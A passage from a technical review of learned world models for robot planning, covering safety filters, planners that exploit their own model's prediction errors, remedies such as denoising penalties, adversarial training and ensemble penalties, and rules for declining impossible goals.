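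On the slippery patch, the errors rose immediately and the filter steered the car away in time. In a second simulation, an arm had to put a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase. With only the model's ordinary errors, the new filter had the fewest failures and about the same success rate as the others. When the researchers delayed the images or changed the model's time step, UNISafe had the fewest failures but often stalled. The new filter had the highest success rate under these conditions, and far fewer failures than the other two filters.

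The hardware task was to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. Four filters each ran on 120 recorded trajectories, half of which had originally failed. When the recorded motion jerked the tomato out of the pan, the new filter and UNISafe prevented many failures, while the other two prevented few. When the images arrived ten steps (two thirds of a second) late, the new filter rescued twice as many runs as the next best.

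The paper also proves a limit on how often errors exceed the radius, but the limit is loose. For a 100-step run with the hardware settings, it allows errors to exceed the radius on up to 62% of steps, and it holds with a probability of only 75%. The experiments are therefore much better evidence for the filter than the theorem.

The violations in these tests came from model errors, many of which the researchers had created on purpose. The actions came from an imitating policy or a recording, so no planner searched for actions that exploited the errors. The goals were also achievable.

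### A direct test of exploitation

*Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (Younger, 2026) built the safety limit into the planner and tested whether the planner exploited its model. A simulated robot drove to a series of goals among circular hazards, and in a harder task it also had to avoid vases. Each episode ended at the first violation or after 1,000 steps.

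A network predicted the robot's distance to the nearest hazard. A plan passed the safety check if this distance, minus a chosen margin, shrank by no more than 5% at each predicted step. CEM and MPPI ranked plans that failed the check below plans that passed. Successive convexification, a gradient-based method, instead replaces the model with a linear approximation around the current plan, solves for the best small change that stays within the limits, and repeats. Younger started it from its previous plan and also from the result of a small MPPI search.

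In the main comparison, 21% of episodes ended in a violation when MPPI was combined with successive convexification, compared with 25% for MPPI alone and 25% for CEM alone. This difference could be due to chance, and across all six trained models it was less than one percentage point. Without the sampled start, the gradient-based method had violations in 58% of episodes.

To test for exploitation, Younger compared the total reward predicted for each plan with the reward the robot then received, discounting later rewards in both. The difference measures optimism in reward instead of distance. With ten-step plans, every planner was optimistic by about 2 units, from 2.05 to 2.19. The gradient-based method without a sampled start had the lowest figure but was by far the least safe. With longer plans, optimism rose to between 2.2 and 2.6, but the combined planner was not significantly more optimistic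 than the sampling planners. Younger found no evidence that it exploited the model more than sampling did.

The result doesn't rule out exploitation. Younger had trained the estimate of later rewards towards the better outcomes in the recordings, so some optimism was expected for every planner. The test also left out the last 299 steps of each episode, because their later rewards were unknown. A violation ends the episode, so this removed the steps leading up to every violation. About two thirds of violations happened in the first 300 steps, so most episodes with a violation contributed almost nothing to the test. If a quarter of episodes fail and the risk is the same at every step, only about a third of the failures should come that early, so the start of an episode seems unusually dangerous. Younger doesn't explain why.

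The safety check gives better evidence about the violations. For each planner, 93% to 98% of violations came within ten steps of a plan that had failed the check. A violation followed about one in 30 such plans, but only about one in 2,000 plans that passed. Most violations therefore don't fit the explanation that the model mistook an unsafe plan for a safe one. The robot carried out plans that failed the check because it had no fallback when the search found nothing better. Optimistic predictions could still have led it into a dangerous position more than ten steps earlier. Failing the check also means only that the robot was predicted to come too close too quickly, not that it would collide.

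On the harder task, widening the margin from zero to 0.1 or 0.2 metres cut the combined planner's violation rate from 37% to 13%, but widening it to half a metre raised the rate to 43%. On 26% of steps with the half-metre margin, the planner found no nearby plan that met the limit. A margin that no plan can keep resembles an unreachable goal, because the planner must choose among plans that all fail. The experiment did not deliberately include unreachable goals.

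More search didn't make the sampling planners safer either. When the number of samples per round increased from 512 to 65,536 on the easier task, CEM's violation rate rose from 18% to 26% and MPPI's from 23% to 24%. With 120 episodes per planner, CEM's increase could be due to chance.

### What a proof of safety guarantees

In *Pixels to Proofs*, Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) surround each plan with a "tube", a region meant to contain the latent states the robot will actually pass through. They first measure the model's errors on held-out recordings and set a limit that a new error should rarely exceed. For a plan of $T$ steps with an accepted failure probability of $\delta$, they allow each step's error a chance of at most $\delta/T$ of exceeding its limit, so the chance that any error does so is at most $\delta$. The planner then calculates how errors within these limits could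 build up and how far its controller can correct them. It keeps the whole tube, not only the planned path, outside the region that a classifier marks as unsafe.

The theorem shows that, under several assumptions, the real latent states stay inside the tube for the whole plan with probability at least $1-\delta$.

- The errors on the planner's own actions must be statistically interchangeable with those in the calibration data. Here the calibration data came from expert recordings, while the planner chooses actions by a search that may favour errors. The planner also has to stay among familiar latent states, but it can still choose unfamiliar actions there.
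- The error limits calculated along the planned path must also cover the errors at the states that the robot actually visits.
- The controller must work for a linear approximation of the model. The proof adds no allowance for the error of that approximation.

Physical safety also requires the classifier to recognise unsafe states. Nath and colleagues calibrate it separately, so it has its own chance of error. In the rope task, they also set the accepted failure level for the model's errors at 0.4. Even if that level applies to a whole plan, the theorem guarantees only a 60% chance of staying in the tube.

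The experimental results were more encouraging than this suggests. The researchers tested 35 combinations of start and goal in each of three simulated tasks. The first task had a height limit on a carried cube, the second had an obstacle under a rope held by two arms, and the third, Reacher, had a forbidden range for a joint. The table gives the share of trials without a violation.

| Planner | Cube | Rope | Reacher |
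|---|---|---|---|
| Safety limit with tubes | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Safety limit without tubes | 31% | 69% | 100% |
| No safety limit | 0% | 54% | 0% |
| No limit in the planner, but a latent safety filter | 0% | 37% | 100% |

The violations in the third row come mostly from the task, because the planner had no information about the limit. With the cube, the model's training had also made the arm tend to lift it high. The gap between the first two rows suggests that prediction errors caused many of the remaining violations. But a tube also keeps the robot farther from the limit, and the study didn't test whether a fixed margin would have worked as well. It also didn't separate errors that made a plan look safer from other errors. The goals were reachable, and planners without the limit reached 83% to 100% of them.

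### The cost of refusing safe actions

A filter can prevent every collision by rejecting every action, so its failure rate means little without a measure of what it stops. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) measures what a filter stops when a ball moves through a simulated U-shaped maze. Each episode had one extra block in a random place. A CEM planner given a goal image steered the ball, and the filter braked whenever it rejected an action.

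The researchers grouped similar latent states and actions into cells. A filter that makes one decision per cell can block every recorded dangerous action only by also blocking all the safe actions in the same cells. They call the share of safe actions in these cells the overlap. A trained filter can make finer distinctions within a cell, but a high overlap suggests that the latent state separates safe from dangerous actions poorly.

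They compared three filters, each calibrated to accept about 2% of dangerous actions. The first used the planner's latent state, the second used a latent state also trained on safety labels, and the third used a separate encoder trained only on those labels. In the table, the figures for goals reached cover only episodes with a reachable goal, while those for contacts cover all episodes.

| Filter's input | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Block dangers accepted | Goals reached | Contacts |
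|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | – | – | – | 72% | 48% |
| Planner's latent state | 96–97% | 30% | 15% | 39% | 4% |
| Latent state also trained on safety labels | 94–96% | 32% | 12% | 32% | 1% |
| Separate safety encoder | 44–46% | 16% | 3% | 72% | 7% |

The first two filters prevented most contacts, but the planner reached about half as many goals with them. The third filter did not reduce the number of goals reached. In the planner runs, it used a slightly different classifier, which rejected 19% of safe actions instead of 16%.

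Mootz and colleagues traced the difference to missing information. They built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the position of the block, so that the same action was safe in one and dangerous in the other. The block was visible in the images, but the planner's encoder gave the two scenes almost identical latent states, and its filter failed to distinguish any of the pairs. The filter accepted 15% of the dangers that the block caused, but it still met its 2% target because the target is an average over all dangers, most of which involved walls. The calibration also used random actions, so the filter may not meet the target for actions that a planner selects.

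#### Goals behind the block

In 41 of the 150 episodes, the block lay between the ball and its goal, so the ball could not reach it. Mootz and colleagues don't report these episodes separately, but the published percentages narrow the possible counts to a small range. Without a filter, at least 40 of the 41 ended in contact with the block or a wall, compared with 30 or 31 of the 109 episodes with a reachable goal.

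This is a large difference, but model exploitation may explain little of it. An episode ended at the goal, at the first contact or after 60 actions, so the ball had more time to hit something when the goal was impossible to reach. Goals behind the block were probably also farther away and required more turns. At least 23 of the 41 episodes ended at a wall, which the missing block doesn't directly explain. The planner's score counted only distance to the goal, so it might have pushed against the block even with an accurate model.

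The filter with the separate encoder reduced contacts in these 41 episodes to three to five. In the others, the ball made no contact within the 60 actions.

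## Experiments with remedies

A safety filter blocks a bad action after the planner has chosen it. Other remedies try to stop the planner from choosing plans that the model overrates. They keep the search near recorded behaviour, change which plan the planner selects, improve the model or penalise uncertain predictions. Most raise success rates in simulation, some by a lot, but much of the gain seems to come from recorded demonstrations, which can supply good plans even when the model is wrong. No experiment deliberately gave the planner an impossible goal, and none of the methods has a useful rule for declining one.

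### Keeping the search near recorded behaviour

#### A penalty on unfamiliar trajectories

After their reactor plan broke its pressure limit, Boney and colleagues added a penalty for plans unlike the recordings. They trained a denoising autoencoder, a network that receives a short stretch of recorded measurements and actions with random noise added and learns to remove the noise. During planning, the network $g$ receives each stretch $x_t$ of a candidate plan, and the planner adds

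$$\alpha \sum_t \lVert g(x_t) - x_t \rVert^2$$

to the plan's cost, where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The network barely alters familiar stretches, so they cost little. For noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the ideal denoiser is

$$g(x) = x + \sigma^2 \nabla \log p(x),$$

where $p$ is the probability density of the noisy recordings. Its correction therefore points towards more familiar trajectories.

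Besides the reactor, Boney and colleagues tested the penalty on Half-Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner with six motorised joints. CEM's average score rose from 10,955 to 12,967, but scores varied by about 3,000 between runs, so the rise is weak evidence that the penalty helped. The effect was much clearer for Adam, a gradient method, which scored 12,796 with the penalty but failed completely without it because its actions drove the simulator into unstable states. On a simpler task with a single control, the planners didn't exploit the model's errors and the penalty made little difference.

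The denoiser is a learned network too, so a planner might exploit its errors. Boney and colleagues argue that this won't happen because the denoiser learns the slope of $\log p$ directly. But the squared penalty is zero wherever that slope is zero, which includes the point halfway between two equal clusters of recorded trajectories. If half the recordings pass a post on the left and half on the right, the penalty may not rule out a plan that goes straight into the post.

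The penalty also discourages exploration. When the agent collected its own training data, it learned quickly at first but stopped improving after about 10 episodes. On the harder tasks, it never matched the eventual performance of PETS, Boney and colleagues' baseline planner.

#### Learned proposals with short corrections

Liu and colleagues found that gradient search in AntMaze kept lowering the predicted cost after the executed plans had stopped improving. Their remedy, CriticJEPA, uses the world model mainly to compare plans that another network generates.

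1. Train a generator on stretches of recorded actions, each paired with the latent states where it started and ended. Every recording reaches some state, so this needs no rewards or success labels.
2. When planning, give the generator the current state and the goal, and draw many candidate plans. Do this at each level of the world model.
3. Optionally, improve every candidate with a few gradient steps on $C(a) + \frac{\lambda}{d}\lVert a - a_{\text{prop}} \rVert^2$. Here $C(a)$ is the predicted cost, $a_{\text{prop}}$ is the original proposal, $d$ is the number of entries in the plan and $\lambda$ is 0.1. The second term is an anchor that penalises departures from the proposal.
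4. Choose the candidate with the lowest predicted cost, leaving out the anchor.

The table gives results for 450 AntMaze episodes across three separately trained world models.

| Planner | Success | Planning computation per episode (trillion operations) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | 67.6% | 131.0 |
| One proposal, no comparison | 44.7% | 0.25 |
| Best of many proposals | 78.7% | 1.62 |
| Best of fewer proposals after five anchored steps | 89.1% | 5.11 |

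The proposals were much less overrated than the results of gradient search, with a mean optimism of 1.2 compared with 17.4. But when the model chose among eight plans, the realised cost was only slightly lower with the proposals (23.0 against 24.3). Choosing among more proposals helped. In the test that had tracked gradient search at 720 saved states, choosing among 100 proposals gave a realised cost of 20.2, while gradient search never got below 22.8.

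CriticJEPA also chose fewer impossible subgoals. On the 50 AntMaze tasks, the share that appeared to lie inside walls fell from 2.31% to 0.31%.

On the cube task, a single proposal solved every episode without using the world model to compare plans, while gradient search solved about half. This success came from imitating recordings, so it is weak evidence about whether the planner exploited the model. With a two-level model, five anchored steps on a small set of proposals lowered success to 92%. On PushT with a three-level model, CriticJEPA raised success from 9.3% to only 22.7%. The method also requires training new generators for each world model, and the computation figures don't include that training.

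#### Retrieved demonstrations

Jia and colleagues used demonstrations without training a generator. They cut recorded demonstrations into short action sequences and retrieved those whose start and end positions best matched the robot's current and goal positions. For each test task, they excluded all demonstrations from the trajectory that supplied the goal.

The experiments then compared several ways to use the retrieved windows. A warm start replaces 100 of the 300 samples in CEM's first round with these windows, and the search continues as usual. Expand adds the windows to the final candidates and uses the model to choose among them. Average executes the mean of the 30 nearest windows without using the model.

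| Tasks | Warm start, DINO-WM | Warm start, JEPA-WM | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| PushT, 96 episodes | 80 | 79 | 44 |
| Wall, 64 episodes | 59 | – | 3 |
| Metaworld, 168 new tasks | 100 | 102 | 127 |

Ordinary CEM solved 62 PushT episodes with DINO-WM and 68 with JEPA-WM, and 39 Wall episodes with DINO-WM. Most failures on these tasks were search failures, so better starting plans helped. On PushT, Expand solved 78 episodes with DINO-WM and 82 with JEPA-WM, and it still solved every episode that CEM had solved. The 30 additional episodes it solved had all been search failures.

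On Metaworld, where the failures were scoring failures, the model was poor at scoring even demonstrations. In the replays described earlier, the window it chose from 30 did only a little better than a random pick and solved at most 87 of the 168 tasks. The mean of the same windows solved 127.

A simple calculation explains how averaging can beat choosing. Suppose each window is $w_k = w^* + b + \eta_k$, where $w^*$ is a plan that works, $b$ is an error shared by all the windows and $\eta_k$ is independent scatter with covariance $\Sigma$. If the realised cost near $w^*$ is quadratic with matrix $Q$, the mean of $K$ windows has an expected cost of

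$$b^\top Q b + \frac{\operatorname{tr}(Q\Sigma)}{K}.$$

The expected cost of a window picked at random follows the same formula without the division by $K$, so averaging 30 windows removes most of the cost due to scatter. An accurate model could reduce the cost further by selecting a window whose scatter happens to cancel $b$.

Averaging fails when the windows are good plans individually but can't be combined. In Wall, the demonstrations pass through the door at different times, so their mean misses the door.

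Average also depends heavily on knowing where the robot should end up. When Jia and colleagues retrieved windows by starting position alone, Average solved 13 of the 168 Metaworld tasks. On RoboCasa it fell from 88 of 90 tasks to 60, fewer than the 69 the arm solved by standing still. With the goal position included, the single nearest window also solved 88 RoboCasa tasks, so averaging added nothing there. In more than half of the Metaworld tasks that Average solved and the warm start didn't, the warm start had placed the object correctly but left the hand in the wrong place. If only the object's position counts, Average's lead over the warm start could be due to chance.

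A warm start doesn't protect against a bad model. With DINO-WM on 96 new PushT episodes, it solved 86 at full precision, 44 with the predictor's numbers rounded to 5 bits, and 6 at 4 bits. Average solved 53 at every precision because it doesn't use the predictor. Jia and colleagues set a rule in advance for switching from the warm start to Average once scoring failures became common. Across both models and all levels of precision, the rule solved 678 of 960 episodes, compared with 530 for always using Average. Trying both methods on development tasks would have led to the same choices.

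Caselli and colleagues' data-supported macro-actions and WorldPlanner's action sampler, both described earlier, also keep the search close to the recorded data. All these methods need recordings that contain something close to a solution.

### Changing which plan the planner selects

#### Scoring the predicted end state in two ways

*Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* adds a second term to the planner's cost. A decoder estimates physical quantities, such as positions, from each predicted latent state. The planner then minimises

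$$E(a) = \lVert \hat z_H - z_g \rVert^2 + 10\,E_{\text{state}}(a),$$

where $E_{\text{state}}$ is the average squared difference between these estimates and the goal's values over the last two predicted states. A plan that looks good in the latent space but puts the object in the wrong place therefore gets a worse score. The method, LEAP for short, also starts from a plan proposed by a network trained on demonstrations, improves it with a gradient method called L-BFGS, and clips the actions to the permitted range.

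With the same released LeWorldModel weights, LEAP succeeded in 94.8% of trials across four tasks, compared with 77.5% for CEM. The gain was 38 percentage points on the cube task, 15 on the two-room task, 14 on Reacher and 2 on PushT. Planning took 1.28 seconds per trial with LEAP and 1.20 with CEM.

Most of this gain, about 14 of the 19.5 percentage points, came from changes other than the second term. In a separate set of 50 trials per task, CEM succeeded in 77.0%, LEAP without the second term in 91.0% and the full method in 96.5%. The learned proposal may account for much of the 14 points, since CriticJEPA's proposals solved the cube task by themselves, but the experiments don't separate its effect from that of the new optimiser. The same trials were also used to choose the settings, which probably inflates the full method's result slightly.

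Both terms use the same predicted state, so they aren't independent checks. If the model wrongly predicts that a cube the arm missed will stick to it, the decoder will probably place the cube at the goal too. The second term can catch a misleading latent distance, but it won't reliably catch a wrong prediction. In the paper's results, LEAP's first plans had 6.7% less decoded error than plans chosen by latent distance alone. This is a weak test because LEAP minimises that error directly, and the comparison uses predicted states rather than executed ones.

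LEAP is also sensitive to its settings. On Reacher, success was 86% without the second term, 68% with a weight of 1 or 3, and 92% with a weight of 10. Raising the L-BFGS iterations from 10 to 20 lowered success from 92% to 78%. The extra optimisation may have exploited the model, but 50 trials are too few to establish this. LEAP also needs numerical values for the goal, which a robot with only a photograph of the goal may not have.

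#### Averaging neighbouring plans

*Action from Adjacent Set in Physical Space Outperforms the Best Prediction* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) starts from the idea that a plan with a misleadingly low cost may be an isolated fluke. If several similar plans also have low costs, their region is more likely to contain a real solution.

They first tested how often the planner chooses such flukes. In the simulated cube task, they executed every plan in 32 candidate pools, using goals that specified only the cube's position. The lowest-cost plan worked in 12 pools when each held 72 plans, but in only 2 when each held 288. Every pool of either size contained at least one working plan. When the goals also specified the cube's rotation, the number fell from 11 of 32 to 1. This is much stronger evidence that extra candidates can do harm than the small changes in the earlier search tests.

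The explanation is a version of the optimizer's curse. If each bad plan independently has a probability $F$ of scoring below some low cost, the probability that at least one of $n$ bad plans does so is

$$1 - (1 - F)^n.$$

If $F$ is 1%, the chance that at least one bad plan gets a very low cost is 52% for 72 bad plans and 94% for 288. A larger pool also contains more good plans, so the result depends on how often each kind gets a very low cost.

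Their method, adjacent set action reconstruction, keeps the 80 plans with the lowest costs and compares their first blocks of five actions. It finds the plan whose three nearest neighbours are closest on average, then takes 12 plans near it. The executed plan is

$$a_{\text{out}} = 0.9 \sum_{i} w_i a_i + 0.1\,a_{\min},$$

where the weights $w_i$ favour plans that are close to the centre and cheap, and $a_{\min}$ is the plan with the lowest predicted cost. The robot executes the first block and replans. The method needs no further training.

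The main test had 75 tasks in which the arm, already holding the cube, had to carry it to a lower target and release it. The table gives success rates with latent distance as the cost.

| Plans in the pool | Lowest-cost plan | Least isolated plan | Average of neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | 6.7% | 18.7% | 34.7% |
| 144 | 5.3% | 21.3% | 29.3% |
| 288 | 13.3% | 14.7% | 32.0% |

The average did much better, although it still failed about two thirds of the tasks. The lowest-cost rule succeeded 10 times with 288 plans and 5 times with 72, unlike in the pools where the researchers executed every plan, where more plans did not help. Replanning may have limited the harm from a bad choice, or the difference may be due to chance.

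On a broader set of 512 cube tasks, the gain was small. The lowest-cost plan succeeded on 71.1% of tasks, an ordinary average of the elites on 72.1% and the average of neighbours on 74.2%. Many CEM planners already execute the mean of their elites, so the improvement over usual practice is about 2 percentage points. On the 42 tasks that required grasping, lifting, carrying, lowering and releasing, successes fell from five (11.9%) to two (4.8%). Li and colleagues also tested a variant of the method on Reacher and PushT and found no clear benefit.

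The method assumes that good plans cluster and overrated ones don't. A systematic error may break this assumption. If the model predicts that any near miss will pick up the cube, many similar near misses will have low costs and form a dense cluster. CEM can also create clusters by sampling near plans that scored well in earlier rounds, whether or not those scores were right.

### Changing the model

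#### Training on the planner's mistakes

*Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* measured optimism for two planners using the same DINO-WM model in a simulated maze. Optimism grew during the search with gradient descent, but there was almost none with CEM. Younger found similar optimism with both kinds of planner in the safety tests, so the difference may depend on the task and the model.

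The paper tried two ways of retraining the model. In online world modelling, the planner makes a plan with gradient descent, the simulator executes it, and the model trains on what really happened. Repeating this should correct the model wherever the planner exploits it. Adversarial world modelling doesn't need a simulator. For each recorded step, it finds a small change to the latent state and the action, $\delta_z$ and $\delta_a$, that makes the model's prediction worse, then trains the model to reduce that error. The objective is

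$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\max_{\delta_z,\,\delta_a} \lVert f_\theta(z_t + \delta_z,\ a_t + \delta_a) - z_{t+1} \rVert^2\Bigr],$$

where $f_\theta$ is the predictor and limits on $\delta_z$ and $\delta_a$ keep the changes small. The table shows success rates with replanning.

| Task | Gradient descent, original model | Gradient descent, online training | Gradient descent, adversarial training | CEM, original model |
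|---|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | 76% | 76% | 92% | 92% |
| PointMaze | 68% | 88% | 98% | 92% |
| Wall | 80% | 80% | 96% | 82% |
| Reacher | 42% | – | 76% | 66% |

Online training helped only in the maze, and it didn't reduce the gap between predicted and realised costs. Adversarial training reduced the gap and helped on every task. With it, gradient descent did about as well as CEM or better, in roughly a tenth of the time. On two further tasks, one with a rope and one with loose grains, gradient descent and CEM scored almost the same.

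The researchers conclude that gradient descent fails mainly because the predicted cost has many small dips where the search gets stuck, and that adversarial training smooths them out. Their plots of the cost around a PushT plan support this. But the training teaches the model to predict the original next state even after the action has changed, although the changed action might lead to a different state. The model could therefore learn to ignore small differences that matter, such as between a grasp and a near miss. The researchers do report that large perturbations can lower performance. They have not tested the method on a physical robot.

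#### Collecting data where the model is unreliable

Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, argue that wrong but plausible predictions come mainly from gaps in the training data. They trained a model on 200 simulated tasks and developed three warning signs that need no labels. One is how much a predicted latent state changes when it is decoded into an image and encoded again. On 9,000 recorded sequences held back from training, all three signs had a rank correlation of about −0.8 with the quality of the model's rollouts.

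Hansen and Wang then used the re-encoding error to collect new data. At each decision, the agent imagined several action sequences and executed the one with the largest re-encoding error. They collected 50 trajectories for each of 10 tasks the model had never seen, trained the model further and scored a CEM planner's performance from 0 to 1.

| Source of the new data | Planning score |
|---|---|
| No new data | 0.276 |
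| Standing still | 0.163 |
| Random actions | 0.228 |
| Actions with the largest warning sign | 0.325 |
| Expert policy | 0.362 |
| Human player | 0.362 |
| All sources combined | 0.390 |

Targeted collection achieved more than half of the gain from expert data without needing an expert. Training on additional data from random actions produced a lower score than adding no data. The scores come from only three episodes per task, so small differences are unreliable. They also measure overall performance rather than how often the planner exploited the model.

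Hansen and Wang's experiment addressed a different problem from the maze study, so the results don't necessarily conflict. In the maze study, online training failed and the researchers concluded that more data would not be enough. Hansen and Wang's model had no data from the new tasks, and their planner used CEM. The DINO-WM models in the maze study already had recordings of their tasks, and gradient descent may have failed because of the shape of the predicted cost. New data can fill a large gap in a model's training without removing the small errors that send gradient descent in the wrong direction.

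Targeted collection is also risky on hardware because it selects actions whose results the model can't predict well. Hansen and Wang worked only in simulation, where a collision does no damage.

### Penalising uncertain predictions

A planner can avoid uncertain predictions without new data by adding a penalty to its cost:

$$C_{\text{pen}}(a) = \hat C(a) + \lambda \sum_t u(\hat z_t, a_t).$$

Here $\hat C(a)$ is the predicted cost, $u$ is the uncertainty at each step and $\lambda$ sets how much it counts. One common choice for $u$ is the disagreement within an ensemble of $K$ networks,

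$$u(z, a) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \lVert \hat f_k(z, a) - \bar f(z, a) \rVert^2,$$

where $\hat f_k$ is the prediction of network $k$ and $\bar f$ is their mean. In the earlier invented example, the planner preferred a wild swing with a predicted cost of 3.1 to the nearest approach at 4.0. It would choose correctly if the swing's penalty were more than 0.9 larger.

The idea grew out of ensemble planners such as PETS, which Chua and colleagues introduced in 2018. PETS runs each plan through several networks and averages the results, which reduces the effect of any one network's error, but it has no separate penalty. Two later methods for learning a policy from recordings, MOPO and MOReL, guard against model error explicitly. According to *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models*, MOPO penalises uncertain rollouts and MOReL builds a deliberately pessimistic model.

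An ensemble alone doesn't prevent exploitation. Boney and colleagues' Half-Cheetah planners used PETS ensembles, but planning with Adam still failed completely until they added the denoising penalty. More recently, Seo and colleagues' safety filter prevented many failures by treating high ensemble disagreement as a failure. That filter checks one action at a time, so the result may not carry over to a planner that searches for low penalised costs.

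Disagreement also can't reveal an error that all the networks share. Suppose network $k$ predicts the true next state plus $b + \eta_k$, where $b$ is the same for every network. Then $b$ cancels when we subtract the mean, so $u$ depends only on the differences between the $\eta_k$. If all the networks make exactly the same error, the penalty is zero however large $\lambda$ is. Shared errors are likely when the networks learn from the same recordings. For instance, if a jar rises in every recording when the arm pushes upwards, the networks may all predict that it would rise through a fixed shelf. In the earlier test with a slippery patch, the ensemble's disagreement stayed low until the car hit an obstacle.

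One of Hansen and Wang's warning signs has the same weakness. It measures how much a single network's predictions vary when the network starts from different random noise. An error that the network has learned firmly will appear in all the predictions.

A strong penalty can also make the planner reject a good plan because the recordings contain nothing like it. If every plan that leads to the goal is unfamiliar, the planner may choose a familiar one that achieves nothing.

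### Declining an impossible goal

A planner that minimises a penalised cost still executes the best-scoring plan, even if its score is very poor. To decline a goal, it would need a rule for deciding when no plan is good enough.

LEAP's rejection rule applies only when no candidate has a finite score. This catches numerical errors, but an impossible goal normally gives finite scores, so LEAP would still act.

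A method called RC-aux comes closer because it estimates whether a goal is reachable. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive but Not Plannable*, train a network to estimate whether one latent state can be reached from another within a given number of steps. Let $R$ be the highest such estimate for the goal along a predicted rollout, on a scale from 0 to 1. The planner then uses the cost

$$C_{\text{RC}} = C \cdot \max(m,\ 1 - \lambda R),$$

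where $C$ is the ordinary latent cost, $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1, and $m$ is a small positive number that keeps the factor above zero. A plan that seems to bring the goal within reach gets a discount. If the goal is impossible and $R$ is correctly zero for every plan, no plan gets a discount and the planner chooses exactly as it would have without the term. A mistaken estimate can make matters worse. With $\lambda = 0.85$, an $R$ of 0.5 for the wild swing would reduce its cost from 3.1 to about 1.8.

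With the same trained model, the discount raised success on reachable goals from 93.2% to 98.0% in the two-room task and from 81.2% to 87.2% on Reacher.

Refusing whenever $R$ is low wouldn't be reliable either. The estimate covers only the steps left in the rollout, so it should also be low for a reachable goal that is far away. During training, RC-aux treats states from different recordings as unreachable from each other, even though a route between them may exist.

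The table lists the goals in each experiment and what the method would do if no plan could reach the goal.

| Remedy | Goals in the tests | Response to an impossible goal |
|---|---|---|
| Denoising penalty | A reachable reactor target, and standard movement tasks | Choose the best plan that looks familiar |
| CriticJEPA | Standard navigation and manipulation goals | Choose the best proposal |
| Retrieved demonstrations | Mostly goals with a known solution | Use the nearest windows, however poor the match |
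| LEAP | States 25 steps later in a recording | Choose the plan with the lowest finite score |
| Average of neighbours | Mainly cube goals taken from expert trajectories | Average a group of low-cost plans |
| Adversarial training | Standard tasks and recorded body poses | Choose the lowest-cost plan under the new model |
| Targeted data collection | Tasks scored by reward | Choose the highest-scoring plan under the new model |
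| RC-aux | Standard navigation and manipulation goals | Choose by latent cost, without a discount |

For the goals beyond the rollout horizon in Metaworld's standard protocol, Expand made no difference, as described earlier.

A simple refusal rule would compare the chosen plan $\hat a$ with holding still, and act only if

$$\hat C(\text{hold still}) - \hat C(\hat a) > \tau.$$

The threshold $\tau$ would have to exceed the amount by which the planner usually underestimates a plan's cost, or overrated plans would pass. In Jia and colleagues' Metaworld tests, the realised cost of the lowest-cost candidates that failed exceeded their predicted cost by a median factor of 2.3, so $\tau$ would have to be large. The planner would then also reject plans that make small but real progress and plans that must first move away from the goal.

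The rule also can't detect a hidden obstacle, such as glue under a cube, before the first attempt. After that, the robot could stop and ask for help if several plans in a row end much farther from the same goal than it predicted. Researchers could test this with the predicted costs and camera images that these planners already produce.
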